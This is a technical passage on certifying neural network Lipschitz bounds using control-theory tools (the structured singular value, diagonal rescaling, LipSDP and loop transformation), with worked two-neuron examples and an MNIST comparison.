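$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 8 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

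Its spectral norm is 8, so the test covers every $\Delta$ with norm below 1/8. This limit is exact if $\Delta$ can be any matrix. If the only nonzero entry of $\Delta$ is 1/8, and that entry feeds the first output into the second input, the signal passes through the gain of 8 on every trip around the loop and never through the gain of 2. It comes back unchanged, so the loop is unstable.

A diagonal $\Delta$ cannot make that connection. The signal has to pass through both gains and both unknowns, so one trip around the loop multiplies it by $16\,\delta_1\delta_2$. The loop fails only if $\delta_1\delta_2 = 1/16$, which requires at least one of the unknowns to have size 1/4 or more. The small-gain test doesn't account for the diagonal structure, so it is too conservative by a factor of 2.

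### The structured singular value

The definition of μ replaces "any matrix" with "any matrix of the allowed shape". Let $\mathbf{\Delta}$ be a set of block-diagonal matrices, such as all the diagonal ones. Then

$$\mu_{\mathbf{\Delta}}(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\, \|\Delta\| : \Delta \in \mathbf{\Delta},\ \det(I - M\Delta) = 0 \,\}},$$

and $\mu_{\mathbf{\Delta}}(M) = 0$ if no allowed $\Delta$ makes $I - M\Delta$ singular. In the example, the smallest diagonal $\Delta$ that breaks the loop has size 1/4, so μ is 4. Taking the reciprocal makes μ behave like a gain, since a larger value means that a smaller disturbance is enough.

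Packard and Doyle allow two kinds of block. A *full block* can be any matrix of its size, and a *repeated scalar block* multiplies several signals by the same unknown number. The entries may be complex, because control engineers use complex numbers to describe shifts in timing. If $\Delta$ is one full block, μ equals the spectral norm of $M$. If $\Delta$ is one repeated scalar block, μ equals the spectral radius of $M$, the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue. Every other structure gives a value between these two.

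Computing μ is NP-hard in general (Mushtaq, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022, *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty*). Fu proved in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* that if the unknowns must be real, even deciding whether μ is zero is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an upper bound within any factor of μ in the real case, even one that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

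### An upper bound from rescaling signals

In practice engineers instead compute an upper bound, which they obtain by changing the units of each signal. Let $D$ be an invertible matrix that commutes with every allowed $\Delta$, so that $D\Delta = \Delta D$. (This scaling $D$ is unrelated to the slope matrices $D_k$ in the formal constant.) If $\Delta$ is diagonal, $D$ can be any diagonal matrix with positive entries. If $\Delta$ has a larger full block, $D$ must scale all the signals in that block by the same factor.

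Since $\Delta = D^{-1}\Delta D$, and since $\det(I - AB) = \det(I - BA)$,

$$\det(I - M\Delta) = \det(I - M D^{-1} \Delta D) = \det(I - D M D^{-1} \Delta).$$

The matrices $M$ and $DMD^{-1}$ therefore become unstable with exactly the same $\Delta$ and have the same μ. Their spectral norms can be very different, though, and each of those norms is an upper bound on μ. Choosing the best $D$ gives

$$\mu_{\mathbf{\Delta}}(M) \;\le\; \min_{D}\, \bar\sigma(D M D^{-1}),$$

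where $\bar\sigma$ is the largest singular value, or spectral norm. (Sometimes no single $D$ reaches the minimum, and the scales can only approach it.) For the loop with gains 8 and 2, measuring the first signal in units twice as large corresponds to $D = \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12, 1)$. Both gains become 4, so the bound falls from 8 to 4, which is μ.

Finding the best $D$ is a convex problem. Packard and Doyle show that, with $X = D^\top D$, the condition $\bar\sigma(DMD^{-1}) < \beta$ holds exactly when $M^\top X M - \beta^2 X$ has only negative eigenvalues. For a fixed $\beta$, this matrix is linear in $X$, so a solver can test that value with a *semidefinite program* (SDP), a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalue. The solver can then search for the smallest $\beta$ that works.

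### When the scaled bound is exact

Let $S$ be the number of repeated scalar blocks and $F$ the number of full blocks. Building on Doyle's earlier work, Packard and Doyle showed that the scaled bound equals μ for every matrix if the blocks are complex and

$$2S + F \le 3.$$

An unknown number that acts on only one signal is a full block of size 1 × 1, so it adds 1 to $F$. The loop with gains 8 and 2 has two such blocks, which is why scaling gave the exact answer. For every structure outside the limit, Packard and Doyle found matrices for which the bound exceeds μ.

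*The gap between complex structured singular value and its upper bound* shows that, across all matrices and block structures, no fixed factor limits how far the upper bound can exceed μ. Still, Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu (1997), in *A Dual Formulation of Mixed and on the Losslessness of Scaling*, repeat Packard and Doyle's observation that the bound is usually close to μ in practice if the blocks are full and complex.

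For some matrices, the bound is exact for any number of blocks. Meinsma and colleagues give a short proof, simplifying one by Young, that this is true of any matrix of rank 1. Colombino and Smith (2015), in *A Convex Characterization of Robust Stability*, prove the same for matrices without negative entries. Both results have direct uses for networks.

Slopes are real numbers, and allowing them to be complex can raise μ. Meinsma and colleagues construct a 3 × 3 matrix with three separate unknown numbers for which μ is 1 if the first unknown must be real and $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ if all three may be complex. A more elaborate bound designed to exploit real unknowns still gives 1.73 for this matrix, even when the first unknown must be real. For a network, the larger value leads to a valid but smaller certificate.

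### Closing the loop around a network

A feedforward network has no feedback loop, and the aim is to bound its gain rather than prove it stable. Control engineers face the same problem when they want to limit, for example, how strongly wind disturbs an aircraft. *dkpy*, a Python package for robust control (Adams, Dahdah and Forbes, 2025), uses the standard remedy of feeding the output back to the input through one more unknown block. This block is fictitious and only serves to turn a question about gain into one about stability.

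For a network, let $d = \Delta_0 e$, where $\Delta_0$ is a full block. With two hidden layers, the matrix of the closed loop is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & W^2 \\ W^0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & W^1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Signals can only travel in a circle, from the input through each layer to the output and back. Define the *worst-case gain* of the network as

$$G = \max_{\|\Delta_k\| \le 1} \big\| W^\ell \Delta_\ell W^{\ell-1} \cdots \Delta_1 W^0 \big\|,$$

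with each $\Delta_k$ of the allowed shape. If all the blocks, including $\Delta_0$, have size at most $t$, a trip around the circle amplifies a signal by at most $t^{\ell+1} G$. Some choice of blocks reaches this figure, because $\Delta_0$ can turn the most amplified output change back into the input change that produced it. The loop therefore first fails when $t^{\ell+1} G = 1$, and since μ is $1/t$ at that point,

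$$G = \mu_{\mathbf{\Delta}}(M)^{\ell+1}.$$

Any upper bound on μ, raised to the power $\ell + 1$, thus bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. The formal constant never exceeds $G$, because it is the same maximum over a smaller set of slopes.

Fu's hardness result does not apply to matrices of this circular form. With one unknown per neuron, μ is zero only if no chain of nonzero weights connects the input to the output, which a computer can check quickly.

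### One block per layer gives back the product

How much the analysis gains depends entirely on the shape of the blocks. Suppose first that each layer's activations form one full block, so that $\Delta_k$ can be any matrix with norm at most 1. Let $v_k$ be the direction that $W^k$ stretches most and $u_k$ the direction in which the stretched vector points. Now choose

$$\Delta_k = v_k u_{k-1}^\top.$$

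This matrix has norm 1. It takes the most amplified signal leaving one weight matrix and turns it into the direction that the next weight matrix amplifies most. Starting with the input change $v_0$, the signal grows by $\|W^0\|$, then by $\|W^1\|$, and so on, which gives

$$G \ge \|W^\ell\|\,\|W^{\ell-1}\| \cdots \|W^0\|.$$

The composition rule gives the opposite inequality, so the two sides are equal. With one unrestricted block per layer, the worst case is exactly the product of the layer norms, so computing μ does not improve the bound.

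For the two-neuron network, the block that attains the worst case is

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the resulting gain is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.162$. The entries off the diagonal carry part of each neuron's signal into the other neuron's output. No elementwise activation can do that.

The choice of $\Delta_k$ follows an observation by Packard and Doyle, who show that the smallest $\Delta$ that breaks a loop can always be chosen to have full blocks of rank 1. In the previous section, the layers' combined gain could equal the product of their norms only if their singular vectors aligned. A full block removes that condition because it can rotate any direction into any other.

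### One block per neuron

If each neuron has its own block, $\Delta_k$ is diagonal and every neuron gets its own scaling factor. Let $\Lambda_k$ be a diagonal matrix with a positive factor for each neuron in layer $k$. The slopes commute with these factors, so $\Lambda_k^{-1} \Delta_k \Lambda_k = \Delta_k$. Inserting them on both sides of each activation changes nothing in the product $W^\ell \Delta_\ell \cdots \Delta_1 W^0$. One can then group each factor with the neighbouring weight matrix and take norms, as Kuang and colleagues do, to obtain

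$$L \;\le\; \min_{\Lambda_1, \dots, \Lambda_\ell} \big\| W^\ell \Lambda_\ell \big\| \, \big\| \Lambda_\ell^{-1} W^{\ell-1} \Lambda_{\ell-1} \big\| \cdots \big\| \Lambda_1^{-1} W^0 \big\|.$$

The right-hand side is the *rescaled product*. It can never exceed the layer-norm product, which is the case with every factor equal to 1.

This bound is the same as the one from μ. In the closed loop, $DMD^{-1}$ contains the rescaled weight matrices arranged in a circle, and its largest singular value is the largest of their norms. Multiplying all the factors of a layer by a common number raises one norm and lowers the next by the same ratio. With the best $D$, all $\ell + 1$ norms are equal, and raising their common value to the power $\ell + 1$ gives the product of the norms.

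In the two-neuron network, let the factors be $a$ and $b$. The product of the two norms is

$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{4}{a^2} + \frac{1}{b^2}} = \sqrt{5 + \frac{a^2}{b^2} + \frac{4b^2}{a^2}}.$$

The scaled bound is smallest at $a^2 = 2b^2$, where it equals 3. The rescaled input and output weights are then $(1.414, 1)$ and $(1.414, -1)$, each with norm $\sqrt3$. Scaling lowers the bound from 3.162 to 3, which raises the certified radius at input 3 from 0.95 to 1.

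With $\delta_1 = 1$ and $\delta_2 = -1$, the output change is $2 + 1 = 3$ times the input change, so 3 is the worst-case gain. No other choice of factors, and no other method based on gains alone, can give a tighter bound. Packard and Doyle's condition guarantees in advance that the best factors give the exact worst-case gain, because two neurons and the fictitious block make $F = 3$.

For one hidden layer with a single input, a single output and any number of neurons, the minimum rescaled product is $\sum_i |p_i q_i|$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the input and output weights of neuron $i$. This is again the worst-case gain, as the result on rank-1 matrices implies. The layer-norm product equals this minimum only if the sizes of the input weights are proportional to the sizes of the output weights. They are proportional in the earlier example of 100 identical neurons whose outputs cancel, so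 scaling leaves the bound there at 100.

Scaling can remove a mismatch between layers when the mismatch lies along individual neurons. In the earlier example with the matrices $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$, the layer-norm product was 6 and the true constant was 2. The factors $(3, 1)$ turn the first matrix into the identity and the second into $\mathrm{diag}(1.5, 2)$, so the bound becomes 2, which equals the true constant. But diagonal factors cannot rotate a signal, so they do not correct misalignment in general.

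Colombino and Smith's theorem covers the case where no weight is negative. The worst slopes then all equal 1, and the rescaled product equals $\|W^\ell W^{\ell-1} \cdots W^0\|$. The previous section showed that the formal constant is at least this large for ReLU and tanh, so the rescaled product equals the formal constant for such networks.

The theorem also gives other networks a valid Lipschitz bound that requires no optimisation. Replacing every weight with its absolute value cannot lower the norm of any rescaled matrix, so the best rescaled product is at most the norm of $|W^\ell|\,|W^{\ell-1}| \cdots |W^0|$. This norm is the bound, and it is 3 for the two-neuron network. The bound can be loose for wide layers with mixed signs. A 100 × 100 matrix of random ones and minus ones has a norm of about 20, but the matrix of absolute values has a norm of 100.

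### Finding the scales

Packard and Doyle cite a result of Safonov and Doyle that the largest singular value of $DMD^{-1}$ is a convex function of the logarithms of the scaling factors. If the relative factors within each layer are fixed, choosing the best common factor for each layer turns the largest norm into the geometric mean of the norms. Minimising a convex function over some of its variables leaves a convex function of the others, so the rescaled product is also convex in the logarithms of the scaling factors. A local search therefore cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum.

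A fast way to find good starting factors is Osborne's iteration, which Mushtaq and colleagues describe for general loops. Applied to a network, it visits the neurons one at a time. It multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{length of the outgoing weight vector}}{\text{length of the incoming weight vector}}}$$

and divides the outgoing weights by the same number, so that both vectors end up with the same length. Changing one neuron disturbs its neighbours in the adjacent layers, so the iteration sweeps through the network until the factors settle. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 1, and both become 1.414. The second neuron is already balanced. One sweep thus reaches the optimal bound of 3.

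Osborne's iteration does not always find the best factors, because it minimises the sum of the squared entries instead of the spectral norms. A complete calculation has three steps:

1. Start with all factors equal to 1, or with Osborne's factors if they give a smaller product.
2. Minimise the product of the norms over the logarithms of the factors, using a standard gradient-based optimiser.
3. Recompute the norm of each rescaled matrix with a method that never underestimates it, such as Gram iteration, and multiply the results.

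Only the last step affects whether the certificate is valid. Any positive factors give a valid upper bound, so stopping the optimiser early makes the bound looser but still valid. Rounding each factor to a power of 2 before the last step avoids rounding errors when rescaling the weights, provided no number becomes too large or too small to store.

Searching for bad slopes shows how much more scaling could achieve, because any choice of −1 or 1 for every neuron gives a lower bound on $G$. Packard and Doyle describe a power iteration that searches for bad blocks in general loops, and Mushtaq and colleagues stop improving their upper bound once it is close enough to the lower bound, for example within 5%. If the gap is small for a network, better factors cannot help much, and any large improvement must come from using more facts about the activations. The lower bound applies to the worst-case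 gain, not to the network's Lipschitz constant, which may be far smaller.

### A test on an MNIST network

Kuang and colleagues measured the effect of scaling on the small MNIST network used to compare three bounds in the first section. The network is a ReLU classifier with three weight matrices and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained to 97% test accuracy. They started with all 200 factors equal to 1 and minimised the square of the rescaled product over the logarithms of the factors.

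For comparison, they ran ECLipsE, which solves one SDP per layer and also uses the fact that ReLU's slopes are never negative. ECLipsE approximates LipSDP, a larger SDP for the whole network, which they expected to take several times as long.

| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-norm product | 26.78 | not reported |
| Rescaled product | 21.94 | 0:31 |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4:46 |

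Rescaling lowered the bound by 18%, which increases every certified radius by 22%. ECLipsE lowered it by 33%, which gives the 50% larger radius in the earlier comparison.

Kuang and colleagues conclude that scaling provides more than half of the SDP method's advantage in about a tenth of the time. The "more than half" figure holds for the bound, where scaling accounts for 54% of the reduction, but not for the certified radius, where it accounts for only 44% of the increase. ECLipsE's value may also be above what LipSDP would give, in which case scaling's share of the possible improvement is smaller. The times come from different solvers, with ECLipsE's set to a very strict tolerance, so their ratio could change with other settings.

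The MNIST test used a single small network, and Kuang and colleagues call it a tabletop experiment. They add that the difference between the SDP methods and the rescaled product almost disappears in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, but they give no figures. The networks for which the layer-norm product is loose by factors of thousands or more are much deeper, so the test does not show how much scaling helps there.

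### Equivalent networks with very different products

For ReLU networks, the scaling factors also correspond to rescalings of the weights. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can divide the neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda > 0$ and multiply its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ without changing what the network computes.

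The layer-norm product does change. In the two-neuron network, applying $\lambda = 100$ to the first neuron gives

$$f(x) = 100 \max(0,\, 0.02x) - \max(0, x).$$

The function and its Lipschitz constant of 1 are unchanged. The input weights now have norm 1.0002 and the output weights have norm 100.005, so the product rises from 3.162 to 100.03. At input 3, the certified radius falls from 0.95 to 0.03. Since $\lambda$ has no upper limit, Kuang and colleagues conclude that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large layer-norm product.

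A large product can thus come from how the weights are written down rather than from the function they compute. The rescaled product avoids this problem because it is a minimum over every possible choice of factors, so it is 3 for both versions of the two-neuron network. Tobler and colleagues exposed the bug in a certifier by rescaling a whole layer by one number. That kind of rescaling does not change even the ordinary product, because the factor cancels between the two norms.

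Tanh does not have this property, so rescaling a tanh network's weights in this way would change its outputs. The rescaled product is still a valid bound for the original network because the derivation inserts the factors around the slopes, which are fixed numbers for any given pair of inputs, and does not use the rescaled weights to compute the network's outputs.

### How the problem differs from ordinary control

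In ordinary control, $M$ describes a physical system that responds differently to slow and fast signals. It is a different matrix at each frequency, so stability requires μ to stay below a limit at every frequency. Adams and colleagues' software checks a grid of frequencies, which could miss a dangerous value between grid points. Its examples are based on an aircraft whose rudder and ailerons do not respond exactly as modelled. A feedforward network has no feedback except through the fictitious block, and its $M$ is one fixed matrix of real numbers that does not depend on frequency, so a single calculation is enough.

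In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) treat the network as a system that changes over time, with layer $k$ describing its behaviour at time step $k$. This lets them work through the layers one at a time.

The uncertainty also has a different meaning in control engineering, where an engineer does not know exactly how an actuator will behave and any behaviour within the limits might occur. For the modelled system, μ is therefore an exact criterion, since some permitted behaviour makes the loop unstable whenever μ exceeds the limit. Errors in a network's weights would be uncertainty of this kind. An activation, however, is a known function that we treat as unknown to make the problem manageable. If the bound is too large to certify an input, the slopes responsible may be ones that the activation can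 never produce.

*Structured Input-Output Modeling and Robust Stability Analysis of Compressible Flows* (Bhattacharjee, Mushtaq and colleagues, 2024) takes the same approach in fluid dynamics, replacing the known nonlinear terms in the equations for a compressible gas with unknown blocks that keep part of the terms' structure. At subsonic speeds, this gave less pessimistic stability estimates than an analysis that ignored the structure.

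The bound therefore depends on which known facts about the activations the replacement keeps. The rescaled product does not use the fact that activation functions never decrease, a weakness that *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) notes in the naive bound. In the two-neuron network, the worst case reaches 3 only if the second neuron has a slope of −1, which ReLU never has. Excluding such slopes brings the worst case back to the formal constant of 2.

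## Using the fact that activations are monotone

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019. Unlike the layer-norm product and the rescaled product, it uses the fact that activations never decrease. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) gives this as the reason LipSDP improves on the layer-norm product.

### What non-negative slopes rule out

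In the two-neuron network $f(x) = \max(0, 2x) - \max(0, x)$, ruling out negative activation slopes lowers the worst-case slope of $f$ from 3 to 2. If the second neuron's activation could fall as its input rose, the negative output weight would turn that fall into a rise and add it to the first neuron's. Without negative slopes, the worst case occurs when the second neuron is switched off.

To use monotonicity in an optimisation, let $z$ be the change in a neuron's input and $w$ the change in its output. Since $w = \delta z$ with a slope $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

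$$w(z - w) = \delta(1-\delta)\,z^2 \ge 0.$$

When a ReLU's input changes by $z$, its output changes by an amount $w$ that satisfies $w(z - w) \ge 0$, because the slope between any two points on its graph is between 0 and 1. An inequality like this, which is quadratic in the changes and always holds, is called a *quadratic constraint*. For example, if the input rises from −1 to 3, then $z = 4$ and $w = 3$, so the left-hand side is 3. A slope of −1 would give $w = -4$ and a left-hand side of −32, which violates the constraint. For an activation with slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the constraint becomes $(w - \alpha z)(\beta z - w) \ge 0$.

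Setting $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 1$ gives the gain condition $z^2 - w^2 \ge 0$. The two conditions are related by

$$z^2 - w^2 = (z-w)^2 + 2w(z-w).$$

If $w(z-w)$ is non-negative, the right-hand side is too, so the monotone constraint implies the gain condition, but the gain condition does not imply the monotone constraint. In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) use the same comparison for recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into their inputs. They prove that any weights passing their stability test for slopes in $[-1, 1]$ also pass the test for $[0, 1]$. One sentence of the proof swaps the two conditions, but the matrices support the direction stated here.

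### Adding the constraints for one hidden layer

For a network with one hidden layer, $z = W^0 d$ and the output change is $e = W^1 w$. We want the smallest $\rho$ for which the constraints guarantee $\|e\|^2 \le \rho\,\|d\|^2$, since $\sqrt\rho$ is then a Lipschitz bound.

Give each neuron's constraint a non-negative weight $\lambda_i$, called a *multiplier*, and add the constraints together. The sum is non-negative for any changes the network can produce. Now suppose that

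$$\|W^1 w\|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\, w_i (z_i - w_i) \;\le\; \rho\,\|d\|^2$$

holds for all vectors $d$ and $w$, with $z = W^0 d$. For changes that the network can produce, the sum only makes the left-hand side larger, so dropping it leaves $\|e\|^2 \le \rho\,\|d\|^2$. For values of $w$ that violate the constraints, the sum can be negative, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy. The multipliers thus stop impossible signals from determining the bound.

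With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix $T$, the condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & W^{0\top} T \\ T W^0 & W^{1\top} W^1 - 2T \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The matrix is linear in $\rho$ and the multipliers, so minimising $\rho$ is a semidefinite program.

LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron, while LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer. Kuang and colleagues list several later methods built on the same principle, including ECLipsE, the faster approximation in the earlier MNIST comparison.

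### The two-neuron network in full

With a common multiplier $\lambda$, the condition for the two-neuron network is

$$(w_1 - w_2)^2 + 2\lambda\big[w_1(2d - w_1) + w_2(d - w_2)\big] \le \rho\, d^2.$$

The left-hand side has a maximum over $w$ only if $\lambda > 1$. Inserting that maximum leaves

$$\rho \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(5 + \frac{1}{2(\lambda - 1)}\right).$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = 1 + 1/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.316$, where it equals 4.331. The LipSDP-Layer bound is the square root of this minimum, $(\sqrt{10}+1)/2 \approx 2.081$.

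A common multiplier enforces only the sum of the neurons' constraints, $w \cdot (z - w) \ge 0$, which places $w$ in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to $z$. For $d = 1$, $z = (2, 1)$, and the point in the ball that changes the output most is $w = (1.79, -0.29)$. There, the second neuron's output falls although its input rises, which violates its constraint by 0.375. The first neuron satisfies its constraint with 0.375 to spare, so the two amounts cancel and the summed constraint still holds.

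Separate multipliers prevent this cancellation. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 2$, the following identity holds for all $d$, $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$4d^2 - (w_1 - w_2)^2 = 2w_1(2d - w_1) + 4w_2(d - w_2) + (2d - w_1 - w_2)^2 + 2w_2^2.$$

The first two terms on the right are the weighted constraints, and the other two are squares. The output change is therefore at most $2|d|$, and LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of 2. No choice of multipliers can give a smaller one, because slopes of 1 and 0 satisfy both constraints and give exactly 2, which is the formal constant.

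| Method | Bound | Certified radius at input 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-norm product | 3.162 | 0.95 |
| Rescaled product | 3 | 1.00 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 2.081 | 1.44 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 2 | 1.50 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 1 | 3.00 |

LipSDP-Layer can give a looser bound than the rescaled product. For the equivalent network $100\max(0, 0.02x) - \max(0, x)$, LipSDP-Layer gives 50.5, while the rescaled product is still 3. LipSDP-Neuron still gives 2 because, like the rescaled product, it has a free factor for each neuron.

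### Several hidden layers

With more hidden layers, each layer contributes its own weighted constraints. With $z^{k+1} = W^k w^k$ as before, the condition becomes

$$\|W^\ell w^\ell\|^2 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} w^{k\top} T_k (z^k - w^k) \;\le\; \rho\,\|d\|^2 \quad \text{for all } d, w^1, \dots, w^\ell.$$

For two hidden layers, the matrix form is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & W^{0\top} T_1 & 0 \\ T_1 W^0 & -2T_1 & W^{1\top} T_2 \\ 0 & T_2 W^1 & W^{2\top} W^2 - 2T_2 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

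Each additional layer adds a row and a column of blocks. The zeros are there because only neighbouring layers interact directly. The small MNIST network from the earlier comparison, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, has 200 multipliers in LipSDP-Neuron and two in LipSDP-Layer.

### Why LipSDP never exceeds the norm products

The identity that relates the two constraints also proves that LipSDP-Layer is never worse than the layer-norm product. Applied to whole vectors and rearranged, it reads

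$$\|w^k\|^2 = \|z^k\|^2 - \|z^k - w^k\|^2 - 2\,w^k \cdot (z^k - w^k).$$

Let $g_k = \|W^k\|$ and choose the multiplier $t_k = (g_\ell\, g_{\ell-1} \cdots g_k)^2$ for layer $k$. The output change satisfies $\|e\|^2 \le t_\ell \|w^\ell\|^2$. Replace $\|w^\ell\|^2$ using the identity, then use $\|z^\ell\| \le g_{\ell-1}\|w^{\ell-1}\|$ to move back one layer. Repeating this down to the input gives

$$\|e\|^2 + 2\sum_k t_k\, w^k \cdot (z^k - w^k) \;\le\; (g_\ell \cdots g_0)^2\,\|d\|^2 - \sum_k t_k\,\|z^k - w^k\|^2.$$

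The last sum is never negative, so dropping it leaves the LipSDP condition, with $\sqrt\rho$ equal to the layer-norm product. The argument uses no property of the activations, so it holds for all vectors, as the condition requires. LipSDP-Layer minimises over all multipliers, so its bound is at most this product.

The same steps work if we rescale the network by replacing each weight matrix $W^k$ with $\Lambda_{k+1}^{-1} W^k \Lambda_k$ and each change $w^k$ with $\Lambda_k^{-1} w^k$, leaving the network's input and output unscaled. The multipliers become $T_k = t_k \Lambda_k^{-2}$, one for each neuron. The LipSDP-Neuron bound is therefore at most the rescaled product for every choice of scaling factors, including the best one.

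The improvement comes from the terms dropped in the proof, which are zero only if every neuron that carries part of the change has slope 1. In the two-neuron network, the best factors for the rescaled product correspond to multipliers of 1.5 and 3. With those multipliers, the bound is 3 without these terms and $\sqrt5 \approx 2.236$ with them. Reducing both multipliers by a third gives the optimal bound of 2.

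### The same numbers by loop transformation

*Loop transformation* uses monotonicity without an SDP. It splits an activation with slopes in $[0, 1]$ into its average linear part and a remainder:

$$\phi(z) = \tfrac12 z + \psi(z).$$

The slopes of $\psi$ lie between −½ and ½, and for ReLU, $\psi(z) = \tfrac12|z|$. With one hidden layer, bounding the linear part and the $\psi$ part separately gives the Combettes–Pesquet bound from the section on norm products. This bound is half the norm of the product of the weight matrices plus half the product of their norms. Combettes and Pesquet published it in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019). For the two-neuron network it gives 2.081, the same value as LipSDP-Layer.

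The remainder also acts on each neuron separately, so scaling factors cancel across it as before. The rescaled product, 3, can then replace the norm product in the second term, and the bound becomes $\tfrac12(1 + 3) = 2$, the same as LipSDP-Neuron. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) derives an equivalent scaled bound by applying LipSDP to the remainder alone.

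*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) combines weighting the norms with splitting the activations, using a non-Euclidean norm. In its example, the plain product of norms gives a bound of 10. Either technique alone lowers the bound to 6, and using both lowers it to 4.

With a single input and a single output, the scaled bound equals the formal constant for any number of neurons in one hidden layer. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the input and output weights of neuron $i$, the bound is

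$$\tfrac12\Big|\sum_i p_i q_i\Big| + \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i q_i|.$$

This is the sum of the positive products or the sum of the negative products, whichever has the larger absolute value. The worst-case slopes keep the neurons in that sum and switch off the rest.

With more inputs, LipSDP can give a tighter bound than loop transformation. Loop transformation adds the largest possible contributions of the linear part and the remainder, even if different input directions produce them, while LipSDP requires the same direction for both. For one hidden layer, the LipSDP-Layer bound is never larger than the unscaled loop-transformation bound, and the LipSDP-Neuron bound is never larger than the scaled one. The proof uses the S-lemma, a standard theorem showing that replacing a single quadratic constraint with a multiplier doesn't loosen the bound.

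### Loop transformation in deeper networks

LipLT, the algorithm of Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, works recursively, so the number of terms does not double with each hidden layer as it does in the Combettes–Pesquet bound. For slopes in $[0, 1]$, let $m_k$ bound how much the network amplifies a change on its way to the inputs of hidden layer $k$. Then $m_1 = \|W^0\|$ and

$$m_{k+1} = 2^{-k}\,\|W^k \cdots W^0\| + \sum_{j=1}^{k} 2^{-(k-j+1)}\,\|W^k \cdots W^j\|\; m_j.$$

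The final value, $m_{\ell+1}$, bounds the Lipschitz constant. The first term is the contribution of the change passing through the linear parts alone, and each term of the sum is the contribution that starts from the remainder at layer $j$. Expanding the recursion gives the same total as the full Combettes–Pesquet sum, but the recursion requires only 66 matrix norms for ten hidden layers.

Subtracting each neuron's average slope can worsen the bound if the slope ranges differ between neurons, which can happen when they are computed for a limited region of inputs. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* gives an example with slope ranges of $[0.2, 0.8]$ and $[0.6, 0.7]$. Multiplying the norms gives a bound of 6.22, but subtracting the average slopes raises it to 6.56. Subtracting half of each upper limit gives 6.09, and the paper proves that this choice is never worse than the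 product of norms. Optimising the subtracted slopes numerically gives 5.96. All the weights are positive, so the largest slopes are the worst case and give a formal constant of 5.95.

### How much monotonicity can gain

The loop transformation also limits how far LipSDP can improve on the norm products. Let $u^k = 2w^k - z^k$, which is twice the change in the remainder. The LipSDP condition becomes

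$$\|e\|^2 + \tfrac12\sum_k \big(z^{k\top} T_k z^k - u^{k\top} T_k u^k\big) \;\le\; \rho\,\|d\|^2,$$

with $w^k = \tfrac12(z^k + u^k)$. It must hold for all $d$ and $u^k$, including when all but one of these vectors are zero. Testing them one at a time gives

$$\|T_1^{1/2} W^0\| \le \sqrt{2\rho}, \qquad \|T_{k+1}^{1/2} W^k T_k^{-1/2}\| \le 2, \qquad \|W^\ell T_\ell^{-1/2}\| \le \sqrt2.$$

Multiplying these inequalities together gives a rescaled product with factors $\Lambda_k = T_k^{-1/2}$ on the left and $2^\ell\sqrt\rho$ on the right. We can leave out any neuron whose multiplier is zero, because it cannot affect the output. The best rescaled product is therefore at most $2^\ell$ times the LipSDP-Neuron bound. With one multiplier per layer, the factors cancel, so the product of the layer norms is at most $2^\ell$ times the LipSDP-Layer bound.

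The network of 100 identical neurons with alternating output weights reaches this limit. Its layer-norm product and rescaled product are both 100, while LipSDP-Layer gives 50, which is the formal constant.

In the earlier comparison of SeqLip with the layer-norm product, the product for the ten-layer network was 19,248. The network has nine activation layers, so the LipSDP-Layer bound is at least $19{,}248/2^9 \approx 37.6$, while the grid search found 17.1. Monotonicity could remove most of the looseness in the product, but the LipSDP-Layer bound would still be more than twice the grid-search value.

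### The 2019 experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues first compared methods on networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST to a test accuracy above 97%. LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than SeqLip and the Combettes–Pesquet method. They concluded that its bounds almost matched the true Lipschitz constants, because they were close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices. For ReLU networks, however, that norm is a lower bound only on the formal constant, so the true constants could be smaller than the norm.

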